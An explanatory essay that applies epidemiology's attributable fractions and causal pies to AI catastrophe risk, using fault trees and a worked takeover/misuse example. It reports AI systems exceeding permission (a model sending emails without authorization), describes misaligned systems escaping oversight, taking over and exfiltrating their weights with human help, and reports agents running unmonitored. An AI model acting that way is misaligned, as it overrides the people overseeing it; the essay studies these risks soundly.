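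Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes totals above 100% as a matter of debate. It cites a 2004 article by Rowe, Powell and Flanders, "Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one", in support of such totals, and gives the argument that several risk factors can contribute to the same disease. But Chen and Lee (2018) write in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways* that a sum above 100% clearly "makes no sense" and that the measure needs correcting.

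Their complaint is fair if the fractions are used to divide something up, such as responsibility in court, which is one of the uses they have in mind. A judge who ordered a tobacco company to pay 86% of a worker's losses and an asbestos company to pay 71% would be awarding far more than the worker had lost. But attributable fractions describe overlapping groups of cases, so they can add up to more than 100%, just as the percentages of households that own a car and that own a bicycle can.

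People who want shares that add up to 100% can assign percentages to whole pies instead of slices, because each case belongs to exactly one pie. Hoffmann and colleagues took a step toward this in 2006 by calculating the proportion of patients whose disease was due to particular classes of sufficient cause. Liao and Lee argue in *Weighing the Causal Pies in Case-Control Studies* (2010) that this measure is really another attributable fraction and does not match any one class of pie. Their own method gives each class a single "causal-pie weight".

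In Pearce and Greenland's example, the weights would be 60% for pies containing both smoking and asbestos, 26% for pies with smoking only, 11% for pies with asbestos only and 3% for pies with neither. The attributable fraction for smoking is 86%, the sum of 26% and 60%, and the fraction for asbestos is 71%, the sum of 11% and the same 60%. For the smoking insulators of 1979, the weight for pies containing both would be 72%.

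This presents the facts more clearly than a pair of fractions because it shows the overlap. It still does not separate how much of the disease is due to smoking from how much is due to asbestos, because the largest class belongs to both, and Klebe and colleagues say that the joint part of the effect cannot be apportioned to either.

The weights also depend on assumptions that aren't needed for the attributable fractions. Pearce and Greenland show why with a group of two people. One falls ill from either of two exposures, and the other only from both together. Either exposure alone therefore makes half the group ill, and both together make everyone ill. Because these effects add up, an analyst would give the joint pie a weight of zero, even though one person needed both exposures. The same risks would arise if one person were susceptible only to the first exposure and the other only to the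 second, and then a weight of zero would be correct.

The same ambiguity affects the 35 cases. The four risks are 1 case per 1,000 people with neither exposure, 10 with smoking only, 5 with asbestos only and 35 with both. Each of the two columns below fits these risks exactly.

| What the person's cancer required | If nobody could get it from either exposure alone | If as many as possible could |
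|---|---|---|
| Both exposures | 21 | 25 |
| Smoking | 9 | 5 |
| Asbestos | 4 | 0 |
| Either one | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Removing smoking prevents 30 cases in both columns, and removing asbestos prevents 25, so the attributable fractions are 86% and 71% whichever column is true. But in one column, 60% of people needed both exposures and 11% had an asbestos-only pie. In the other, 71% needed both and none had an asbestos-only pie, unless some of the people in the "either one" row belong in that group.

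Chen and Lee deal with this by assuming that no two pies are completed at the same moment, so each case belongs to whichever pie was completed first. They also assume that none of the causes ever prevents the disease, and that the unknown slices turn up at a constant rate. These assumptions give the weights definite values, but they have to come from knowledge of the disease. VanderWeele and Robins's three-switch light raises a further difficulty, because the two sets of pies that fit it equally well would have different weights.

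Totals above 100% also return when someone uses the weights to choose between interventions. Chen and Lee work through data on an exposure that can cause disease directly or through an intermediate condition, which may also have other causes. They find six pathways to the disease, whose weights sum to 100%. They then estimate what different interventions would achieve by adding up the weights of the pathways each would block. Removing the exposure would prevent 62.8% of cases, and stopping the intermediate condition from leading to disease would prevent 42.4%. These figures sum to 105% because three of the pathways are counted in both.

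For use in court, Chen and Lee do split one of the joint pathways. When the exposure combined with an intermediate condition it had not caused, they assign half of the cases to the exposure, reasoning that there is no further information to go on. Columbia Public Health describes a more general method, which averages the effect of removing each cause over every order in which the causes could be removed, as the Shapley value in game theory does. For the 35 cases, this gives 19.5 to smoking and 14.5 to asbestos, the same result as splitting the 21 joint cases equally. An equal split may be a fair way to divide costs, but a health department that persuaded all these people never to smoke would prevent 30 cases, not 19.5.

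## Which combinations of causes could produce an AI catastrophe?

Epidemiologists can check their causal pies against people who have fallen ill. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe, so researchers have to construct its pies by reasoning about what could go wrong, helped by evidence about current AI systems. Engineers face a similar problem when assessing a new kind of reactor, and some of their methods also apply here.

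### How to build a pie

An analysis must first define the outcome and the period, because they determine which sets of conditions are sufficient. If an AI system gained so much power that people could never again overrule it, but then treated them well, the pie would be complete for someone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. It would still lack a slice for someone who counts only extinction and collapse, such as the system having aims that people could not survive.

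The time period also needs to be defined carefully. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society that has not recovered from a collapse by some date may still recover later. A set of causes could therefore complete a pie for "no recovery by 2100" without completing one for "irreversible collapse".

One practical way to list the conditions is to write down the failure of each defense people plan to rely on. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train the system to have the aims they intend. They then monitor it and restrict its access, so that it cannot do severe harm even if the training failed. This gives two conditions, a misaligned system and failed oversight.

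To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would test whether a model can help someone cause severe harm. If it can, they would add safeguards to keep malicious people from using that capability. They would also use AI to strengthen society's defenses, for example by quickly patching vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. This gives four more conditions: a dangerous capability, a malicious person, failed safeguards and weak societal defenses.

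The next step is to group the conditions into sets that could each produce a catastrophe. One set includes a misaligned system and failed oversight, because working oversight would have stopped the system. The other includes a malicious person and failed safeguards, because failed safeguards do no harm unless someone exploits them. Both sets also require the dangerous capability and the weak defenses.

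A condition belongs in a causal pie only if removing it, while keeping all the others, would prevent the catastrophe. Hatred of humanity fails this test, since a system could do enormous damage pursuing a badly specified goal without being hostile or even conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider persistence, the continuation of an AI process over a long time. They note that one brief action could have lasting consequences, so persistence belongs in at most some pies.

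The last check is whether the catastrophe could still fail to happen when every cause in the set is present. For example, a capable, misaligned system that nobody is monitoring might be running on an isolated computer. To account for this, either "access to the outside world" should be its own slice, or "failed oversight" should include a failure to restrict access.

Checking whether a set of causes guarantees a real catastrophe has no natural end, because someone can always think of another factor that might prevent it. Rothman and Greenland faced the same problem with disease, where most of the component causes are unknown. Anyone drawing a causal pie for an AI catastrophe has to stop at some point and assume that the set is sufficient.

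### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out which combinations of causes could produce a failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

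A fault tree starts with the outcome, called the top event, and works down to the basic failures that could produce it. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate requires all the events below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates this with the "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht. An underwater camera shows migrating fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public watching online can ring a doorbell to alert the lock operator, who can also watch the video. In the paper's fault tree, the lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

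A cut set is any set of basic failures that produces the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would also produce that event. The fish doorbell has five cut sets, but only two are minimal: the power failure alone, and the public and the operator failing together. A power failure plus an inattentive public is also a cut set, but it is not minimal, because the power failure alone would have kept the lock shut.

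A minimal cut set is the same thing as a causal pie. Caltais and colleagues say that fault-tree analysts regard every member of a minimal cut set as a cause, because the failure needs all of them. They also prove that, for a particular failure, every member of every minimal cut set that has occurred counts as a cause under two of the three main versions of a definition of causation popular in computer science. Mackie would have said that neither the lightning nor the cigarette in the barn was a cause, but both would count as causes under these two versions.

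Standard fault trees have no NOT gates, so an additional failure can never stop the system from failing. Each tree therefore has only one possible list of minimal cut sets, and the ambiguity of the three-switch light cannot arise. But if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that current alignment techniques make catastrophic misuse more likely, the *absence* of misalignment could be a slice of some misuse pies, and a fault tree for those pies would need a NOT gate.

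### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI catastrophe. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can repeatedly improve itself. It becomes a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough power to dominate the world. It then uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all be met:

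- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The first three conditions give the AI its power, and the other three lead it to use that power to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. If it were, the first three conditions would arguably be sufficient on their own.

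Researchers dispute several of the conditions. Some doubt that people could build such an AI, and others think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nothing could deter a superintelligence that had a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the sixth condition holds automatically, so it is not a separate slice.

The six conditions are the upper part of a larger tree. The lower part contains more specific events, often with several alternatives. For example, people might build a seed AI using a new kind of design, or they might emulate a whole human brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation. The tree therefore contains many pies with the same general outline.

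Humans can fail to make an AI's goals safe because nobody tries, because the theory is wrong or because the implementation has errors. They can also fail because an adversary interferes and makes the goals unsafe, which Barrett and Baum call "adversary failure". The adversary might be a rogue member of the development team, a competing team or another AI. If the adversary is human, malice and misalignment would be component causes in the same causal pie.

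Barrett and Baum labeled two gates in their fault tree "AND/OR?" because they did not know which type to draw. That part of the tree covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI before launch, and further measures they could take while it was improving itself. AND gates are right if any one measure would be enough to make the AI's goals safe, since all of them would have to fail for the goals to become unsafe. If every measure is essential, a single failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, so the gates should be OR.

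The choice greatly changes the pies. The table shows what this part of the tree would contribute to them, counting the measures taken during self-improvement as one item.

| Gate between measures before launch and measures during self-improvement | Gate between the four measures before launch | Minimal sets of failures |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | One set of five |
| AND | OR | Four sets of two |
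| OR | AND | One set of four and one set of one |
| OR | OR | Five sets of one |

The same five failures can cause a catastrophe only together if an AND gate joins them, or individually if an OR gate does. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates, as an analyst would to the possible values of an uncertain number.

Their account of containment has a similar ambiguity that they do not mention. They write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they say the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* is not contained. The second version makes more sense, because a superintelligence that remained contained would not have a decisive advantage.

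### What has changed since 2017

Barrett and Baum's scenario requires superintelligence, but more recent accounts include causal pies without it. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that at least match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that more limited systems could also become hard to control if people deployed them widely enough or connected them to important decisions.

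The newer accounts also treat misuse as a separate route, in which a malicious person can cause a catastrophe with a system that follows its instructions exactly. Such a person matters in the 2017 tree mainly because they might interfere with a superintelligence's goals.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists, report no consensus on the state of the art in modelling these risks, although the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires companies to use it. Fault trees work best when engineers can identify the possible failures in advance. They can do this for many parts of a reactor, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Any list of pies for AI is therefore likely to be incomplete. If it is, an otherwise accurate risk estimate that adds up only the listed pies will be too low.

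Shah and colleagues sort AI risks partly by whether the user has bad intent (misuse) or the AI system does (misalignment). They chose this division because malicious users and misaligned AI systems require different defenses.

Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights. These two causes belong in the same pie only if each needed the other. The person is not a slice if the system could have copied its weights without help. The system's misalignment is likewise not a slice of the theft if the person would have stolen the weights anyway, though it might still matter for what happened next. Shah and colleagues expect defenses against both misuse and misalignment to be useful against such combinations, but add that some may need defenses of their own.

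*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes another way misuse and misalignment can combine, in which misuse corrupts a system's training and makes the system misaligned. Grey and Segerie expect most real-world AI risks to involve combinations of causes. As evidence, they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category. The analysis shows that the categories overlap, but not how often a catastrophe would *need* more than one cause.

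Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces each of six risks from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

To complete the pie, a sequence like this also needs a malicious person who can produce the agent, since the model does not release anything by itself, and a society that cannot contain the outbreak. Chin's more detailed flowchart includes some of these steps and shows where people could intervene. But it covers only one scenario for each risk and assigns no probabilities, as Chin acknowledges. For a sudden AI takeover, Chin had to borrow the scenario from a work of fiction, because people who warn of that risk rarely describe the physical steps.

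Chin also sketches a scenario that combines several of the risks. A race to develop AI raises tensions between countries, and an authoritarian government then uses AI to carry out a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. The race, the government's intentions and the vulnerable weapons could all be slices of one pie, but the scenario would appear in three places in a list of separate risks.

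Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to drawing separate pies, giving each pathway its own list of factors. The list for a misaligned system acting on its own includes misalignment, capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The list for misuse is shorter, with capability, access, a harmful user and weak safeguards. A system that follows a malicious person's instructions at every step needs little autonomy.

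Sienicki and Sienicki object to formulas that multiply all such factors together for every kind of catastrophe. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so these formulas imply that no catastrophe is possible unless every factor is present. A causal pie also requires all of its own slices, but not slices that appear only in other pies. Sienicki and Sienicki describe their own lists as factors to investigate, and do not claim that every factor on a list is required.

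### Which components are already present?

The strongest evidence concerns dangerous capabilities. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is also evidence about society's defenses, since it implies that many well-protected systems still have flaws an AI can find. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI explained that a model can also reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

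Anthropic treats its Claude Opus 5 model as having capabilities relevant to making known types of chemical or biological weapons. Capability thresholds like this one are warnings that severe harm is possible, but they do not establish that any current model could cause extinction or an irreversible collapse, even if all the other component causes were present.

Malicious people were a danger long before modern AI. Chin cites the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. It is less clear how many people would want to cause a global catastrophe and be competent enough to carry it out with AI's help.

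Most evidence on misalignment and safeguards comes from tests. According to NDTV, an Indian news outlet, a February 2026 Anthropic risk report described instances of Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without permission and assisting in the development of chemical weapons. The unauthorized emails are a mild form of misalignment, and the help with weapons is a failure of safeguards against misuse. But Anthropic later assessed the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low.

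Oversight has also failed at times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

Milder forms of every component have appeared, but in different systems and at different times. A catastrophe would require all the components of one causal pie to occur together, each in a form severe enough to contribute.

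### The worked example

A simplified example makes it possible to count catastrophes. The outcome is an AI catastrophe by the end of this century. There are six component causes:

| Letter | Component | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Dangerous capability | An AI system is capable enough to bring about a catastrophe |
| D | Weak societal defenses | Society could not stop the resulting harm or recover from it |
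| M | Misalignment | A system with that capability has aims its developers and users did not intend |
| O | Failed oversight | Monitoring and restrictions would not stop a misaligned system acting alone |
| A | Malicious actor | Someone wants to use such a system to cause a catastrophe, and is able to try |
| S | Failed safeguards against misuse | Safeguards would not stop a malicious actor using a system that is not misaligned |

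They form three causal pies:

- **Takeover (K, D, M, O):** a misaligned system escapes oversight and causes a catastrophe.
- **Misuse (K, D, A, S):** a malicious actor gets past the safeguards and uses a system to cause a catastrophe.
- **Joint (K, D, M, A):** a misaligned system and a malicious actor help each other cause a catastrophe.

As a formula in the style of Mackie's:

catastrophe if and only if K and D and [(M and O) or (A and S) or (M and A)]

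The joint pie extends the case described by Shah and colleagues. It contains neither O nor S, because the person can do things outside the developer's systems that oversight would have prevented the AI from doing, and the AI can deliberately give the person help that the safeguards would have kept from an ordinary user.

This example assumes 10,000 equally likely futures, all with a dangerous capability (K) and weak defenses (D). M and A are each present in half of the futures, and O and S each have probability q. M, A, O and S are independent, meaning that the presence of one does not make any of the others more or less likely.

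M and A therefore divide the futures into four groups of 2,500. If both are present, the joint pie is complete and a catastrophe is certain. If only M is present, a catastrophe happens when oversight fails, and if only A is present, it happens when the safeguards fail. If neither is present, no pie can be complete, so no catastrophe happens.

| Which of M and A are present | Futures | A catastrophe happens | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
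|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,500 | Always | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| M only | 2,500 | If O is present | 500 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| A only | 2,500 | If S is present | 500 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Neither | 2,500 | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **3,500** | **5,000** | **6,500** |

For any q, the number of catastrophes is 2,500 + 5,000q.

These numbers are illustrative. The probabilities of one half make the arithmetic easy, but no evidence supports them, so the totals of 35%, 50% and 65% are not estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The example is useful for working out what a statement about shares of risk would mean if the causes were fully known.

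The joint pie is the most debatable part, and it matters most when the other defenses are good. One could argue for adding O to it, because good oversight would catch the AI even if it had an accomplice. The pie would then contain K, D, M and O, which are already sufficient for a takeover, so A would be superfluous and the joint pie would disappear. Adding S would similarly turn it into the misuse pie. A separate joint pie therefore makes sense only if a misaligned system and a malicious actor could succeed together where each would have failed alone. If they never could, the totals would fall to 1,900, 4,375 and 6,400.

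The assumption of independence is also a simplification. *Fault Tree Reliability Analysis via Squarefree Polynomials* explains that it is standard for the basic events of a fault tree. If two failures have a common cause, however, the analyst should add that cause to the tree. If malicious people sometimes corrupt a system's training, as Grey and Segerie suggest, M and A would tend to occur together. There would be 5,000 catastrophes at any value of q if they always occurred together, but only 2,000 at q = 0.2 if they never did.

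O and S may well have common causes too. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protective measures can fail together when they rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or technical assumptions. In this example, such a link would change how often the takeover and misuse pies were complete at the same time. It would not change the total number of catastrophes, because no future depends on both O and S.

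Structural causes have no slice in the example, but they can affect how likely the slices are. Competition between developers might lead them to spend less time on both oversight and safeguards. If that raised q from 0.2 to 0.5, there would be 1,500 more catastrophes, although the three pies would not change.

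## What does it mean to say that misalignment accounts for a share of AI risk?

An attributable fraction normally describes a population with many cases of a disease. AI catastrophes offer no such population, because none has happened so far and human extinction could happen only once. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a post on a personal blog, objects to such probabilities for this reason. Without past events, nobody can calculate how often AI catastrophes occur or check whether they are more common when a supposed risk factor is present.

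A forecaster who attributes 60% of the risk to misalignment must therefore mean 60% of something other than the catastrophes that occur.

### Possible futures instead of cases

One solution is to replace the people in the population with possible futures, only one of which will happen, and to weight each future by someone's degree of belief that it will. In the worked example, a forecaster gives 10,000 futures equal weight. At q = 0.2, 3,500 of them contain a catastrophe, so the forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 35% chance of happening.

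Attributable fractions can be calculated over possible futures just as they can over people, but the result then describes a forecaster's beliefs rather than an observed frequency. Two forecasters can study the same evidence and reach different shares without either having miscounted. Events are unlikely to settle their disagreement, since a century without a catastrophe would be compatible with both sets of beliefs.

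Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. There are too few existential catastrophes to test this directly, so a commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests a partial remedy, which is to test the same forecasters on other subjects and hope that the skill carries over. However, *A critique of The Precipice* says there is no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, and its four authors could not agree whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

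A share is harder to test than a probability, because it also depends on how likely a catastrophe would be in a world without the cause. Epidemiologists have the same problem, but they can at least compare smokers with nonsmokers.

### Three percentages that sound alike

For a one-off event, the excess fraction for misalignment is:

(P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe if misalignment were removed)) / P(catastrophe)

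P stands for probability. For a forecaster who puts these two chances at 10% and 4%, the fraction is 60%.

People could easily confuse this with the probability that misalignment is present, given that a catastrophe happens. They could also confuse it with the share of catastrophe stories that someone would label "misalignment" when allowed only one label per story. The worked example gives a different answer for each:

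| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess fraction for misalignment | 71% | 50% | 38% |
| Catastrophes with misalignment present | 86% | 75% | 69% |
| Catastrophes labeled "misalignment" | 14% to 86% | 25% to 75% | 31% to 69% |

At q = 0.2, misalignment is present in 3,000 of the 3,500 catastrophes, or 86%. In 500 of those 3,000, a malicious actor would have caused a catastrophe anyway, because the safeguards against misuse had also failed. Removing misalignment would prevent the other 2,500, which is 71% of the total.

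Misalignment can even be present in a catastrophe without contributing to it. Suppose misaligned systems and malicious actors never helped each other, so that the joint pie did not exist. At q = 0.2, there would then be 1,900 catastrophes, with misalignment present in 1,400. In 400 of those 1,400, oversight would have held the misaligned system in check, and a malicious actor would have caused the catastrophe without the system's help.

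Labeling each catastrophe as either misalignment or misuse is the least informative way to assign shares. Of the 3,500 catastrophes, 500 involve only misalignment, 500 involve only a malicious actor, and 2,500 involve both. Two people who agree on all the facts could attribute 86% of the catastrophes to misalignment or only 14%, depending on whether they label the mixed cases misalignment or misuse.

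Comparing the first two rows helps check whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent. If misalignment never prevents a catastrophe, its excess fraction cannot be larger than the share of catastrophes in which it is present, because removing misalignment would not prevent the others. So a forecaster who attributes 60% of the risk to misalignment but expects to find it in only half of catastrophes has made a mistake, which can be detected before the outcome is known.

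### The shares in the worked example

We compute the excess fraction by removing misalignment (M) from every future and counting the catastrophes that remain. Without M, neither the takeover pie nor the joint pie can be complete, so the only catastrophes left are the 5,000q in which a malicious actor (A) gets past failed safeguards (S). The original total was 2,500 + 5,000q, so removing M prevents 2,500 catastrophes whatever the value of q.

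Removing misuse means removing A. The example treats the two causes symmetrically, so this also prevents 2,500.

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 3,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 |
| Prevented by removing misalignment alone | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Prevented by removing misuse alone | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Share for each cause | 71% | 50% | 38% |
| **Sum of the two shares** | **143%** | **100%** | **77%** |
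| Catastrophes that count twice | 1,600 | 625 | 100 |
| Catastrophes that count once | 1,800 | 3,750 | 4,800 |
| Catastrophes that do not count | 100 | 625 | 1,600 |

(The sums come from unrounded shares.)

A catastrophe counts twice if M and A are present without O or S, because only the joint pie is then complete. It does not count at all if all four are present, because the takeover and misuse pies are then both complete. Most futures with both M and A are of the first kind when defenses are good and of the second kind when defenses are poor.

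At q = 0.5 the two kinds are equally common, and the shares sum to exactly 100%, but only because the 625 catastrophes that are counted twice happen to balance the 625 that are not counted at all. Both causes are present in half of the 5,000 catastrophes. A reader who saw "misalignment 50%, misuse 50%" would probably imagine instead that misaligned systems caused 2,500 catastrophes and malicious people caused the other 2,500.

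The mistake would matter to someone choosing between defenses. If the causes acted separately, perfect oversight would stop all 2,500 takeovers, or half of all catastrophes. In the worked example, it would prevent only 1,250, or a quarter, because a misaligned system can still succeed with a malicious actor's help, and the misuse pie does not involve oversight.

The table also shows that a cause's share can change even when the cause itself does not. As q rises from 0.2 to 0.8, misalignment's share falls from 71% to 38%. Misaligned systems are just as common, and removing them would prevent the same number of catastrophes. The share falls because worse oversight and safeguards have raised the total number of catastrophes from 3,500 to 6,500. A government that tracked only the share might wrongly conclude that alignment research was working.

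The number of catastrophes prevented stays at 2,500 because two changes cancel out. Worse oversight leads misaligned systems to cause more catastrophes on their own, but worse safeguards mean that more of the catastrophes involving both causes would have happened without misalignment. These changes would not generally cancel exactly. Without the joint pie, the number prevented would rise from 900 to 2,400.

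A forecaster who is unsure about q needs to divide the expected number of catastrophes that removing misalignment would prevent by the expected total, rather than average the shares. If q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, there would be 5,000 catastrophes on average, and removing misalignment would prevent 2,500 of them, or 50%. Averaging the two shares, 71% and 38%, gives 55%, which is too high because the case with poor defenses contains more of the catastrophes and should count for more.

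### Ord's existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a closely related measure in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. An existential risk factor is something that makes such a catastrophe more likely, even if it does not directly threaten one.

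Ord's main example is war between great powers. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord imagines pressing a button that would rule out such a war for the coming century, and guesses that this would remove about a tenth of total existential risk. Ord adds that one can measure any other factor by asking "What if you didn't have it?"

Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. Removing the possibility of great-power war would cut that risk by a tenth, from 16.7% to 15%. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe if the cause were removed), the numerator of the excess fraction. Dividing it by the total risk gives the excess fraction, 10%.

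For some purposes the difference is more useful than the fraction. In the worked example, misalignment contributes 25 percentage points of risk at every value of q, so a government that tracked the difference would not mistake worse oversight for progress on alignment. Ord uses differences to compare different kinds of causes. For example, great-power war contributes more risk than asteroids, although of the two only an asteroid is an existential risk in its own right. But a large difference does not make a cause the best one to work on. Levine objects to ranking causes of disease by their attributable fractions without considering what intervention could remove each cause and what else it would change, and the same objection applies to differences.

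Ord told 80,000 Hours that the contributions of risk factors "don't have to add to one", because they overlap. Once one factor is gone, eliminating a second may prevent fewer catastrophes than it would have on its own, or more. In the worked example at q = 0.2, removing misalignment prevents 2,500 catastrophes, and removing misuse afterward prevents only the remaining 1,000. At q = 0.8, removing misalignment also prevents 2,500, but removing misuse afterward prevents 4,000, because many of the catastrophes had two complete pies and preventing them required disabling both.

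Lists of separate risks are harder to turn into excess fractions. Ord gives "unaligned artificial intelligence" a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and puts the total risk at one in six. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 60%, which overstates AI's excess fraction because in some of the futures where AI would cause a catastrophe, something else would have caused one anyway. If the other dangers are independent of AI, they must pose a 7.4% risk on their own to bring the total to one in six. Removing the risk from AI would leave that 7.4%, so AI's excess fraction would be 56%. It would be lower if the other dangers tended to cause catastrophes in the same futures as AI.

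The inputs are also very uncertain. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the risk from other dangers stayed at 7.4%, dividing the AI estimate by three would give AI an excess fraction of 29%, and tripling it would give 79%.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes treating existential risks as nearly independent of one another, because doing so makes "what is the biggest risk?" seem like a sensible question. Ord replies to people who emphasize combinations of disasters that if two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, so it is hard for such pairs to make up much of the total risk.

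This is a fair objection to the worked example, in which misalignment and malicious actors are each present in half of all futures. If each were present in only 1%, and q were 0.2, both would be present in about one catastrophe in 40, and their shares would sum to 101% instead of 143%. The sum can far exceed 100% only if the causes are common or tend to occur together. Ord accepts that a correlation between the events would weaken the argument.

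### Removing a cause or learning that it is absent

Ord describes the thought experiment about war in two ways. In the interview, the experiment involves pressing a button, which would change the world. In the book, as quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he asks how much of the risk would disappear "if you knew" that the great powers would not fight, and knowing this would change only a person's beliefs about the world.

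Looking back at the book later, Ord distinguishes changes in climate risk from changes in our estimate of it. Efforts to cut emissions have made the risk lower than it would otherwise have been. Scientists have also found that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than people had feared, so the risk was always lower than they thought.

The excess fraction is the share of risk that would disappear if misalignment were removed and the other causes stayed in place. In the worked example, learning that misalignment was absent gives the same answer as removing it, because misalignment is independent of everything else. Suppose instead that misalignment and malicious actors always occurred together, which would mean 5,000 catastrophes. Someone who learned that misalignment was absent could infer that there were no malicious actors either, and so no catastrophe. Misalignment would then seem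 to account for 100% of the risk. But removing misalignment while leaving the malicious actors in place would still leave 1,000 catastrophes at q = 0.2, so the excess fraction is 80%.

Forecasters can easily make this mistake when they imagine a future in which AI systems are aligned. They may also picture careful developers and competent governments, and credit alignment with everything those people would have achieved. This is the same error as blaming dementia on little schooling when childhood poverty is responsible.

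### What a meaningful claim must specify

To say what share of AI risk misalignment accounts for, we first have to define misalignment. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists at least five scenarios that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned artificial intelligence" might cover. The system might not be trying to do what its operators want, or it might be trying and make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve a malicious operator. It might promote what people believe they value instead of what they would value after reflection. Or it might cause harm as a by-product of its intended function, for example by destabilizing nuclear strategy. The estimate could include all five or only some of them, and we can't tell how much risk misuse adds without knowing which.

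Misalignment's share also depends on the outcome and the period considered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding one kind of existential outcome does not mean avoiding the others. Misalignment could account for most of the risk of permanent disempowerment but little of the risk of extinction, or the reverse. And if removing misalignment only postponed a catastrophe from 2060 to 2090, that catastrophe would count toward misalignment's share in a forecast ending in 2070 but not in one ending in 2100.

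A claim must also specify what replaces the cause, which "if alignment were solved" does not. The calculation so far replaces each misaligned system with an aligned one and leaves the safeguards against misuse as good as before. But the aligned systems might also be more willing to help malicious people, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear. Suppose that q is 0.2 but that removing misalignment raises the probability of S from 0.2 to 0.5. Then 2,500 catastrophes would remain instead of 1,000, and misalignment's share would be 29% instead of 71%. If the probability of S rose to 0.8, 4,000 would remain, more than the original 3,500, and the share would be −14%.

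"Removing misuse" is just as ambiguous, because it could mean having no malicious actors or having perfect safeguards. At q = 0.2, the first prevents 2,500 catastrophes but the second prevents only 500, because a malicious actor and a misaligned system could still cause a catastrophe together. Misuse therefore accounts for 71% of the risk on the first reading and 14% on the second.

The number of catastrophes prevented also depends on how completely the cause is removed. Levine notes that an attributable fraction assumes that the extra risk disappears suddenly and for good. An alignment method that worked in only half of the futures with misaligned systems would prevent 1,250 catastrophes at q = 0.2, or 36%. That figure might be a better guide to what a research program could achieve, but it is not the share attributable to misalignment.

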